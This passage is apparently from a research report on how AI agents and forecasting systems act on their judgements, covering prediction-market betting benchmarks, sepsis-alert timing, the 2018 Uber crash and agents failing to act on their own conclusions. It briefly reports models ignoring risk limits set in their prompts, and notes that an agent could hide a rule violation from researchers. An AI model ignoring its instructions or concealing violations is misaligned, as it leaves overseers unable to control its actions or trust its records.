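| $10 on trades that pass Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Quarter Kelly on trades that pass the checks | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The checks reject a trade if its price is out of date, the model's confidence is low, few people are trading the contract, or the agent already has too much money on the same event.

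The worst rule here is almost the same as the best one in Gu and colleagues' test. Both make the bet larger when the forecast is further from the price, although one sets the number of contracts and the other sets the dollar amount. The results were probably opposite because the forecasts differed in quality. Raven-Agent's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Betting more on larger disagreements helps if a forecaster's boldest forecasts are usually right, but loses a lot of money if they are usually wrong.

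One of the agent's trades shows how much money can depend on a single estimate. In March 2026, the price implied a 34.6% chance that crude oil would stay below $100 until the end of the month, and the agent put the chance at 82%, with only medium confidence. Full Kelly would have staked 72.5% of the agent's money on that estimate, and quarter Kelly gave a stake of 18.1%.

The replay can't fully separate the effect of the checks from that of the stakes, because Wang and colleagues did not try proportional stakes on the 42 trades that passed. The sample is also small. Their 95% confidence interval for the best rule runs from +3.8% to +30.0%, but it treats the trades as independent, and trades on related events tend to win or lose together. They also used current market prices to value contracts that had not yet paid out.

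Adding 90 trades from an earlier period, all with $10 stakes, raised the average return on trades that passed the checks from −4.7% to +5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. The earlier forecasts were better, with a Brier score of 0.188, so the average return could rise without a change in the stakes.

### When the forecast itself is at fault

In several other tests, language models placed bets, and most of the models lost money. If a model's forecasts were no better than the market's, as was often the case, its losses are not evidence that it acted badly on those forecasts.

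Grady and colleagues' benchmark, KellyBench, simulates the 2023–24 season of English football's Premier League. An agent receives past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, builds its own forecasting model and bets on each day's matches. Five language models each attempted the season five times. All five lost money on average, with average losses ranging from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything.

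On the bets the five models placed, each model's forecasts were less accurate on average than the bookmakers' odds. The odds also included a margin of about 5.3% in the bookmakers' favour. Even with perfect Kelly staking, the models would have lost money over time on those forecasts, so the main failure was in prediction.

Some agents also failed to act on their own staking rules. In 7 of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it when placing bets. In one Kimi K2.5 run, the agent wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function but repeatedly failed to format its commands properly, and finally staked 98% of its remaining money by accident on a match between Burnley and Luton. The function would not have earned the agent much, because its forecasts were worse than the bookmakers', but it would have prevented that bet.

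A bettor with no advantage does best to stop betting. The rules required at least one bet per matchday, so when GPT-5.4 concluded in one run that it could not beat the odds, it bet pennies for the rest of the season. This was the right action given its forecasts, although it did not improve them.

Four leading models produced a similar result when they forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup and placed virtual bets. None had a better Brier score than the betting odds. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, yet their returns ranged from −18% to +10%. Different stakes, different choices of bet and luck may each explain part of that range. Over 104 equal bets at even odds, chance alone typically moves the return by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Betting the same amount on the bookmakers' favourite in every match would have earned more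 than any of the four models did.

For some tests, the cause of the losses is unclear. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each started with $10,000 and traded on Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost money, from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models whose first trades were more often correct tended to do better, but the paper did not compare the models' probabilities with the market's.

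The models' win rates can't replace that comparison, because a contract bought at 20 cents is profitable if it wins more than 20% of the time, while one bought at 80 cents has to win more than 80%. GLM-4.7 won 31% of the positions it held to the end and lost the least money, while an early version of Grok 4.20 won 52% and lost 20%. Most of these positions were on the weather, so the results may not apply well to other subjects. On Polymarket, where the models could search for markets themselves, the same six models lost an average of 1.1% in four weeks, though one of them never traded.

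PolyBench, another test on Polymarket data, has the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues report that most of the models tested lost money under realistic trading conditions, even when they were confident. A confident forecast can still be less accurate than the market price, so the losses could have come from the forecasts or from how the models bet on them.

The strongest evidence of good forecasts followed by bad bets comes from Prophet Arena, described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025). Prophet Arena gave every model the same information about 1,367 real events, so no model could do better by searching more widely. Gu and colleagues report that several models outscored the market and that every one of them lost money. Wang and colleagues more cautiously say that leading models matched the market's accuracy but did not break even. If the models only matched the market, trading costs would be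 enough to explain the losses.

All of these tests used models released before September 2026, and newer ones may forecast or bet better. A better forecaster could reasonably bet more, but deciding how much more would still require a record of its performance against the market.

### Limits in code and limits in prompts

Developers can limit an AI bettor's stakes through instructions in its prompt or through software outside the model that rejects orders that are too large. Prediction Arena used both. Its software blocked trades that the agent could not afford or that would put more than 15% of its account into one market, while the prompt contained general advice on bet size and risk management.

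Wang and colleagues write that only the limits in the software held and that the models frequently ignored the advice. Zhang and colleagues' own report gives no count of how often the models ignored it. KellyBench provides more direct evidence, since nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, and many then bet round numbers or flat amounts.

Models sometimes obey a limit in a prompt. Grady and colleagues told their agents to follow a systematic strategy and not to use any memory of the real season, and warned that breaking this rule would end their betting. GPT-5.4 recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, noted that it should not use this, and followed its model's betting recommendation instead. The researchers saw no violations in the records they examined, although an agent could hide one. A clear prohibition with a stated penalty may be easier to follow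 than general advice about risk.

Software limits prevent only the kinds of losses they were written to cover. Grok 4.20 had a 15% cap on each market, but its account still fell by 9% in about five hours when several related positions lost together. Raven-Agent's software also caps the total across contracts on the same event, the total at risk and the size of each trade. It closes positions that have lost too much and stops opening new ones after a large fall in the account. These limits can't make a bad forecast profitable, but they leave the agent with money to keep trading if its forecasts improve.

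### A procedure for choosing the stake

The evidence supports starting with the forecaster's record. Suppose an agent has $10,000 and forecasts a 75% chance that a contract costing 60 cents will pay out.

1. Correct the forecast. The agent looks at past cases where it disagreed with the market. Suppose that when its forecast was 10 points above the price, the event happened only 4 points more often than the price implied. It should then move its forecast 40% of the way from the price, to 66%. If the record shows no advantage, it should not bet.
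2. Subtract the costs. With a fee of 1.7 cents, the contract costs 61.7 cents. At 66%, it is still worth buying.
3. Look for a reason why the disagreement might be a mistake. In KellyBench, Luton had not played in the top division since 1992 and the league data began in 1993, so an apparent bargain on Luton could simply reflect missing data. One agent saw this and stopped betting on Luton, but it kept betting on the two other newly promoted teams.
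4. Calculate the stake. The Kelly rule gives (0.66 − 0.617)/(1 − 0.617), or about 11% of the agent's money. This is already a fractional stake, because the first step moved the forecast towards the price.
5. Apply the limits in software. If the agent may put at most 5% into related contracts and already has $300 in them, it can stake another $200.

Nobody has tested this exact procedure. Raven-Agent's best rule is the closest to it, and the main evidence for that rule is 42 trades. The first step has the best support, because in theory and in the KellyBench results no choice of stakes reliably makes up for forecasts that are worse than the market's in the bets that matter. The exact limits are a matter of judgement. A 5% cap would have stopped Kimi K2.5's last bet. It would still have allowed the winning oil reserve purchase of just under $10 in Gu and colleagues' trial, where the account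 started with $200. A 2% cap would have cut that purchase by more than half.

The Kelly rule applies only where gains and losses multiply, but the first step can also be useful outside markets. A hospital forecasting next week's admissions can use its usual plan in place of a market price. If it normally prepares 20 extra beds and a new model recommends 30, it can check how past demand compared with both figures. If demand has typically been 40% of the way from the usual plan to the model's recommendation, 24 beds is a better estimate of what it will need. It might still prepare more than 24, because running out of beds usually does more harm than leaving a few empty.

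## Acting while the judgement is still useful

A hospital that correctly decides to prepare 24 extra beds still has to get them ready before the patients arrive. The action window, the time in which a response can still help, might last weeks for a slow-growing tumour and two seconds for a car about to crash. Every step from the first sign of trouble to a working response has to happen within that time.

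### Adding up the delays

Suppose a patient's condition starts to worsen at 08:00, and a treatment can prevent lasting damage only if it begins within four hours. A model correctly detects the problem, and the hospital responds:

| Step | Time taken | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| The model collects data and produces a score | 60 minutes | 09:00 |
| The alert waits in a queue | 30 minutes | 09:30 |
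| A doctor replies | 45 minutes | 10:15 |
| Staff prepare the treatment | 120 minutes | 12:15 |

The treatment is ready after 4 hours 15 minutes, which is 15 minutes too late for the correct warning to help. Saving 15 minutes at any one step would make the warning useful, but saving 10 minutes or producing a more accurate score at 09:00 would not. The same calculation applies to a software agent in a supply simulation whose order arrives after the stock has run out.

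An average delay can be misleading. If the doctor replies within 15 minutes half the time and takes 75 minutes otherwise, the average delay is still 45 minutes. But half the treatments are now ready after 3 hours 45 minutes, in time to help. A hospital should record how many of its alerts lead to treatment within the window, as well as the average delay.

Often, the benefit of acting declines gradually with delay. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase and the delay causes it, a group of patients with 15% mortality under immediate treatment would have about 17.7% mortality after a delay of 4 hours 15 minutes. Treating them half an hour sooner would reduce this to about 17.4%. Every minute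 saved helps a little in such cases, whereas saving time under a fixed deadline helps only if it allows action before the deadline that would otherwise have come too late.

### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctors

An alert can also come too late because doctors have already noticed the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of a model's apparent accuracy came from such alerts in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They studied the first version of the sepsis model sold by Epic, which makes hospital record systems. This is the model mentioned earlier that missed two thirds of sepsis cases in outside testing.

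The researchers used records of 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. The model updated each patient's score every 20 minutes, and a score of 6 out of 100 triggered an alert. The researchers counted doctors as suspecting sepsis from their first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria) or a lactate test (which can show that tissues are short of oxygen). In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

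| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Patients the model flagged before doctors acted were no more likely than average to develop sepsis, which occurred in 4.9% of all stays. The model looked good when measured over a whole stay mainly because it gave high scores to patients doctors were already treating.

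The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. It also had less information early on. The median number of orders in a patient's record was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate these causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So early prediction was difficult even without relying on doctors' orders, though relying on them probably made the fall steeper for Epic's model.

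The method may also have lowered the last figure. The researchers used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, so they had a long time to reach a high one. An order for a lactate test also doesn't prove that a doctor had recognised sepsis, and an alert after the test might still have led to earlier antibiotics. But when the researchers counted every prediction up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was only 0.55.

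Epic released a redesigned version of its sepsis model in 2022, and it does much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors placed the first order. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the health system.

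The hospital's own delays shorten that lead. At the system with a median lead of 84 minutes (1.4 hours), the 30-minute queue and 45-minute reply in the example above would leave the typical patient a gain of 9 minutes. A quarter of the correct alerts there came less than 36 minutes before the doctors' first order, so they would bring no gain. At the system with a median lead of 7.1 hours, the same delays would still leave the typical patient nearly 6 hours. The true gain is uncertain at both systems, because staff could see the alerts and may have placed some of the orders in response to them.

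Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the new version without showing anyone its scores. In 198,494 encounters, its AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis they had trained it on. The AUC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. However, that definition dates the start of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so the 0.89 already excluded most later predictions. The AUC fell to 0.75 when they applied a harder test, counting only predictions made before the first lactate order. This lower figure is still well above the first version's result, though the two studies used different patients and definitions.

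A nurse who looks at the screen also sees the current score, not the highest score the patient will reach. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version had an AUC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 counting every score separately. The first figure measures how well the model flags the right patients at some point, and the second is closer to how well it identifies them at a particular moment.

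The moment that developers train sepsis models to predict may itself be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the formal onset of sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the model predicted sepsis a median of 3.4 hours before formal onset at one typical threshold. If the eight cases were representative, many of the model's correct predictions would come after clinicians would want to start treatment. Some sepsis systems have nevertheless improved care.

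### The last six seconds before a crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to work out what its software had concluded and when.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle. |
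| 5.6 to 1.2 | It reclassifies her, including as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and does not correctly predict her path. |
| 1.2 | It determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second. |
| 0.02 | The human operator begins to steer. |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph. |

The self-driving Uber SUV's system correctly detected that something was there, and it tracked the pedestrian until the crash. The label "bicyclist" was only partly right, since she was on foot. The system's predictions of her path were wrong until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it correctly predicted an imminent collision. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, it classified her at that moment as a bicycle moving into the car's path.

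The changing labels contributed to the delay. The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the type changed. It could then predict that a newly labelled bicycle would travel along its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Each new label removed the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it might have predicted the crossing without settling on a label for her. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep these positions.

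The car's braking limits show roughly when it became too late to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and it had to build up to that rate over 1.4 seconds. From 44 mph, stopping within those limits takes about 41 metres, which the car would otherwise cover in 2.1 seconds. With the one-second hold added, the software had to recognise the danger at least 3.1 seconds before impact. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so it had about 2.5 seconds to work out where she was going, but it took 4.4 seconds. A smaller reduction in speed might have given her enough time to get clear, so the true deadline may have been slightly later.

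At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer stop the car within its limits, but braking could still have made the impact less severe. Tempe police determined that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. Full braking for 1.2 seconds could have reduced its speed by about 24 mph, ignoring the brakes' response time. But Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. After the one-second hold, it would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

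Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the software gave no alert when the hold began. The operator had looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The correct judgement came too late for the software to prevent the crash, and Uber's design then prevented most of the good that judgement could still have done.

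### Being right after the price has moved

In a market, an accurate judgement becomes less profitable as other people trade on the same information. Suppose news raises the true chance of an event to 80% while a contract that pays $1 if it happens still costs 50 cents, and the price then rises by 10 cents an hour. Someone who buys at once makes an average profit of 30 cents before costs. After two hours the profit is 10 cents, and after three hours it is zero, though the judgement is as accurate as before. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021) note in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* that prediction markets tend to pay only the first person to bring a piece of information.

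Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* describes research by Joshua Della Vedova (2026) on 222 million trades on Polymarket. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money overall, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. Traders who were right more often were not more profitable, because they tended to buy after the price had moved towards the correct answer. On average, the automated traders bought more than eight days before a contract's result, while casual traders bought about three days before. Timing accounted for roughly 70% of the automated traders' advantage.

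As in the Prediction Arena test, a high win rate doesn't guarantee a profit, because a late buyer pays more for each contract. If a winning contract pays $1, a trader who wins 70% of bets at 85 cents loses an average of 15 cents per bet, while one who wins 55% of bets at 50 cents gains an average of 5 cents.

This doesn't show that the losing traders were better forecasters. Anyone who buys favourites wins a larger share of their bets, and by the time a late buyer trades, the price often already favours the eventual winner. No group of traders was right more often than the prices implied. The finding is therefore that traders earn nothing from an accurate opinion once the price reflects it. It doesn't show how much someone with better information loses by being slow.

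The comparison between groups also mixes timing with other differences. LeCompte's *Prediction Versus Execution* explains that Della Vedova counted traders as automated if they made more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total, so the group could include some busy people. Automated traders also gained by waiting for others to accept their prices. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, found the same pattern in 588 million Polymarket trades. Successful traders used limit orders, which name a price and wait for someone to accept it, while unsuccessful ones used market orders, which accept the best price available now. A limit order can therefore be more profitable than a market order, even though the information behind it loses value during the wait.

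Early buyers may have less of an advantage in other markets. Della Vedova also studied 14.1 million share option contracts, where traders choose a price level and an expiry date as well as a direction. There, the more accurate traders did make more money.

### Selling early or waiting for the result

The timing of a sale also matters. For *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected web search results every two days for 150 open prediction-market questions, starting on 14 September 2026. After most of the questions had settled, they gave language models the saved results in order and asked for a forecast at each date. They then simulated buying $1 of whichever side a model favoured whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than five points, and compared selling at the next collection date with holding until the question settled.

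| Model | Sold at the next date | Held until the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −13.8 (−23.4 to −2.5) | −5.7 (−28.7 to +19.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −12.4 (−20.7 to −3.6) | −3.7 (−23.7 to +18.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −12.7 (−23.2 to −0.4) | −3.8 (−28.4 to +25.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −10.9 (−20.8 to +0.8) | −5.4 (−28.1 to +20.4) |

The figures are cents gained or lost per dollar staked, with 95% intervals. For every model, selling early lost more on average than holding, but the results for holding are consistent with anything from a loss of about a quarter of the stake to a gain of about a fifth.

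Trading costs may explain much of the difference. On a 50-cent contract with a 4-cent spread, fees and half the spread make an early sale cost about 7.5 cents per dollar staked. Someone who waits for the result avoids a second trade. The gap between the two columns is 5.5 to 8.9 cents, so the models may have gained little or nothing from the extra time itself. Tao and colleagues also found that prices tended to move away from a model's forecast when the two disagreed, which would hurt an early seller.

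The forecasts were also too weak to support a profitable strategy. At the last date before each event, the four models had Brier scores of 0.217 to 0.244, worse than the market's 0.176. The market had started at 0.215, so the best model's final forecasts were about as accurate as the prices when the questions opened. As the events approached, traders learned things that the models missed, and the models' scores stayed roughly flat.

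In one case, the models were ahead of the market in predicting whether a work would score above 90 on the review site Metacritic. Scores above 90 appeared the day after release, and the models raised their forecasts sharply while the market price stayed below 50%. The work did score above 90, so buying quickly would have made a profit. But Tao and colleagues did not find a trading strategy that profited reliably from such cases. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could see the prices and choose its own trades, it made no significant profit.

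### Forecasting for the date of a decision

Some decisions must be made by a fixed date, and a forecast that comes out later cannot affect them. Farmers who depend on the Indian monsoon, for example, may have to choose their seed before they know when the rains will come. Suppose a slow-growing variety earns 100 units if the rains are on time and 40 if they are late, while a fast-growing one earns 70 either way. If the rains are equally likely to be on time or late, both choices earn 70 on average without a forecast.

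The farmer has to buy seed by 5 June. A forecast on 1 June is right 70% of the time, and another on 12 June is right 95% of the time.

| Forecast the farmer can use | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| 1 June, 70% right | 76 |
| 12 June, 95% right, no exchange of seed | 70 |
| 12 June, 95% right, exchange of seed costs 5 | 81 |

The later forecast is much more accurate, but it is useless to a farmer who has already bought seed and cannot exchange it. If the seller charged 5 units to exchange the seed, the farmer could buy the slow-growing variety and swap it if the later forecast predicted a delay. Being able to do this would be worth more than the early forecast. A forecasting service should therefore find out when farmers commit their money, and whether they could commit it later, before working on accuracy.

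### Acting too early

Waiting for a better judgement makes sense only if it leaves time to act. In the first example, the steps after the model's score take 3 hours 15 minutes of a four-hour window, which leaves at most 45 minutes for gathering data. The model took 60. Whether it should use all 45 depends on how much the later data improve the score. If the score is as reliable after 10 minutes as after 45, the other 35 minutes only use up time that the hospital might need for an unexpected delay.

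Scores from the new version of Epic's sepsis model vary so much in the first hour that Epic recommends ignoring them until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so the good results reported above exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Using the early scores might help some of them but would probably cause more false alarms. Faster blood counts would make reliable scores available earlier without changing the model.

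Acting the first time a score crosses the threshold also risks false alarms, because a system that checks often has many chances to be wrong. The typical patient at one of the four health systems had 93 scores. If a healthy patient had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 61%. Requiring two high scores in a row would reduce this to less than 1% and delay each correct alert by 15 minutes, the interval between scores. In practice, an error at one check is likely to persist at the next, so the benefit would be smaller.

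Language models' forecasts can also change without good reason. In Tao and colleagues' test, Gemini's forecasts changed by an average of 8.4 percentage points between dates when it had no record of its earlier reasoning, and they moved in the same direction as the market only half the time. When it kept notes, the average change was 4.5 points, and the forecasts moved with the market 59% of the time. An agent that traded on every change would often pay trading costs for no good reason. But notes can preserve a mistake. Before a decision by Norway's central bank, all four models kept emphasising softer inflation in their notes and lowered the probability they gave to a rate rise. The market price rose, and the bank raised rates.

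The slow part of a response can sometimes begin before the judgement is final. If hospital staff start preparing the treatment as soon as the score is ready, the 120 minutes of preparation overlap with the 75 minutes it takes a doctor to see the alert and reply. The treatment is then ready after 3 hours instead of 4 hours 15 minutes, and the doctor can still cancel it. At the threshold Wong and colleagues used to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would prepare about three to seven unneeded treatments for each one needed. Preparing early makes sense for setting out equipment, but not for mixing an expensive drug that soon expires.

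Uber's one-second hold on braking was also meant to stop the car acting too early. The company feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, which could cause a crash. But at 44 mph, the car travels about 20 metres in that second. It could have started braking while it checked the hazard, then released the brakes if the alarm was false. Even with the limit on how quickly braking could build up, this would have slowed the car by about 6 mph in that second.

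## Getting an agent to do what it has correctly concluded

Researchers use "knowing-doing gap" for two failures to act on a correct conclusion. An agent may describe a procedure correctly but not carry it out, or it may have a correct belief about the world but ignore it when choosing an action.

Suppose an agent that orders stock writes that it should reorder whenever it has fewer than 90 units, then counts 60 and orders nothing. It has failed to follow its own procedure, as the betting agents did when they wrote code for the Kelly rule and never used it. The agent could also fail by correctly writing that the port is blocked, then planning next week's sales as if its shipments will arrive on time. The first failure is easier to fix, because ordinary software can apply a reorder rule every week. Fixing the second requires the agent or another program to work out how the blocked port should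 affect this week's order.

In this research, "knowing" means only that the right conclusion appears in what the agent writes, or that researchers can read it from the model's internal activity.

### Calculating the right choice and making another

Some of the early evidence came from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which tested Gemma 2, a family of small and now old Google models, on a *bandit* task. The agent gets 50 turns, and on each it presses one of several buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the agent doesn't know. The best button so far gives a reasonable reward, but an untried button might give more.

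A standard method, the *upper confidence bound*, scores each button by adding its average payment so far to a bonus that shrinks each time the agent presses that button. In one version, the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of presses. A button with nine presses and an average payment of 0.8 then scores 1.13, while a button with one press and a payment of 0.4 scores 1.4, so the agent should press the second. If there are buttons the agent has never pressed, it should try those first.

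The researchers told the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It correctly worked out which button to press in 87% of decisions. But in those decisions it pressed the correct button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the "greedy" button, the one with the highest score among those it had already tried. These two buttons can differ only while some button is untried, so the typical mistake was to work out that an untried button came next and then press one it had already tried. In games with 10 buttons, the model tried only 6.5 of them on average.

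Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the rewards they earned. Both models made better choices, and the smaller one tried more of the buttons. Adding a point during training each time a model pressed an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. However, the researchers measured the knowing-doing gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained the other two, so their main results don't show how far training closed the gap.

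Making the agent try every button at the start was a much simpler change, and it gave the largest improvement. The 27-billion-parameter model then did almost as well as the standard method. It chose well among the buttons once it had some information about each.

### Twenty-six weeks of stock orders

In the bandit task, a short formula gives the correct action, but most work has no such formula, so it is harder to tell whether a bad result came from a wrong belief or a wrong action. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) introduces a test designed to separate the two. An agent runs the ordering desk of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Every unit in stock or in transit also costs $1 a week.

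Six hidden conditions affect these costs: customer demand, the supplier's reliability, freight rates, congestion at the port, the quality of incoming batches and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only symptoms, such as waiting times at the port, and some of these are misleading. For example, a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like the first week of a real closure. The agent has to explain each week's order in writing, and a second language model records which problems appear in the explanation.

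A random seed fixes all the disruptions before a run begins, and nothing the agent does can change them. This allowed Deb and Krishnan to put different agents through the same 26 weeks. They compared each agent with two rules:

- A simple rule ignores the symptoms. Each week it orders enough to bring the total, including units in transit, up to about 93.
- A *reference policy* is a known good rule that gets the same information as the system under test. This one uses the weekly reports to calculate the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short list.

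If the reference policy could see the hidden conditions, it would do better partly because it had more information, and its lead over the agent would not show how well the agent acted. Deb and Krishnan's measure of skill is:

skill = (simple rule's cost − agent's cost) / (simple rule's cost − reference policy's cost)

An agent's skill is 0 if it does no better than the simple rule and 1 if it matches the reference policy. On seed 1, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore saved $562 of the $2,169 that reading the symptoms well could have saved, which gives it a skill of 0.26.

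Four models each completed 50 runs:

| Model | Disruptions noticed | Average skill | Median skill | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

The models noticed nearly the same share of disruptions, usually in the week they began, and the two with the lowest skill were slightly quicker than the others. Differences in noticing therefore can't explain the differences in cost. On its median run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than a rule that ignored every warning, but a minority of very expensive runs pulled its average down.

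### Freezing and overreacting

On seed 1, the port was congested from week 17 to week 24, while demand rose. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed the growing congestion in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order. The congestion then held up its later orders. By week 22, it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it counted 104 units in transit as four to five weeks of cover and ordered nothing. It had no stock for four weeks in a row, which cost $660 to $823 a week. The reference policy placed modest orders throughout, and these arrived as the congestion cleared.

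DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted on seed 25, where the canal closed for only two weeks. It correctly identified the closure, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew units in and ordered another 80 by sea. It already had 117 units in transit, and customers were buying about 20 a week. The agent still had to pay for the extra stock after the canal reopened, and its skill for the run was −1.45.

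The same model can make both mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule on nine seeds, and on each of them it spent more on air freight alone than the amount it lost by. About nine in ten of those air orders came during a real disruption, so the agent was responding to real problems but overpaying to deal with them.

Deb and Krishnan describe GPT-5.4 as having the opposite fault, because it often named a problem but did not use the tool meant for it. In 63% of the runs with serious quality problems, it never paid for an inspection. But it may often have been right not to, and may have held back because inspections cost too much. An inspection costs $40 and recovers about 70% of the defective units. In a batch of 20 with a 6% defect rate, that is 0.84 units on average. Recovering a unit saves at most $35 ($15 for rework and $20 for a lost sale), so the inspection saves no more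 than about $29.

### How much of the shortfall is a failure to act

Deb and Krishnan also counted how often an agent ran out of stock in a week when it had correctly named a disruption. The rate was 24% to 34% across the four models, and 34% to 43% on the seeds where port congestion lasted for weeks. These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of the knowing-doing gap, because all four models ran out more often in the disrupted weeks they noticed than in those they missed (34% versus 19% for Claude Sonnet 5). This is probably because severe disruptions are easier to notice and also more likely to cause stockouts.

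A shortage can also result from an order the agent placed, or failed to place, weeks earlier, before there was anything to notice. The rate also doesn't measure overspending. Grok 4.5 ran out least often, but its costs were higher than the simple rule's on most seeds, apparently because it paid too much for protection.

The skill score has a different weakness, which is that some of the shortfall in skill may come from poorer forecasts of what would happen next. An agent gets credit for noticing a disruption if it names the right problem, even if it badly misjudges how long the problem will last. Claude Sonnet 5 froze on seed 1 partly because it was wrong about how soon the 104 units would be available, which is arguably an error of judgement. The reference policy also knows the exact probability that each condition will begin or end in a given week, while the models get only a description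 in words.

Each model ran each seed only once, so any single run's score could be partly luck. The averages are more reliable, and the 0.85 gap between the best and worst models is probably too large to be chance. But the test covers only one product and one prompt, and a prompt with advice on ordering might produce different results.

### Beliefs that researchers can read but models don't use

An agent's written explanation is only one sign of what it has concluded. Researchers can also train a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts a fact from a model's internal activity. If the probe works on new cases, the model contains that information in an easily readable form.

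Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes on three open-weight models playing games with hidden information, including a form of poker. The hidden information included an opponent's card and how often an opponent chose each move. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers to direct questions.

Suppose one move scores 10 points if the opponent goes left and nothing otherwise, while another always scores 6. If a probe indicates a 70% chance that the opponent will go left, the first move is better because it scores 7 points on average. A model that plays the second move has the relevant information but has not used it well. Sobotka and colleagues calculate that acting optimally on the probes' readings would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. This figure does not measure how large the improvements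 would have been.

The researchers also wrote these beliefs into the prompt. The models' moves then followed the beliefs more closely, but their payoffs did not consistently rise. A model can therefore be given an accurate belief and still fail to work out the best move. Some of the errors occurred because the models tended to favour particular letters when the moves had labels such as A and B.

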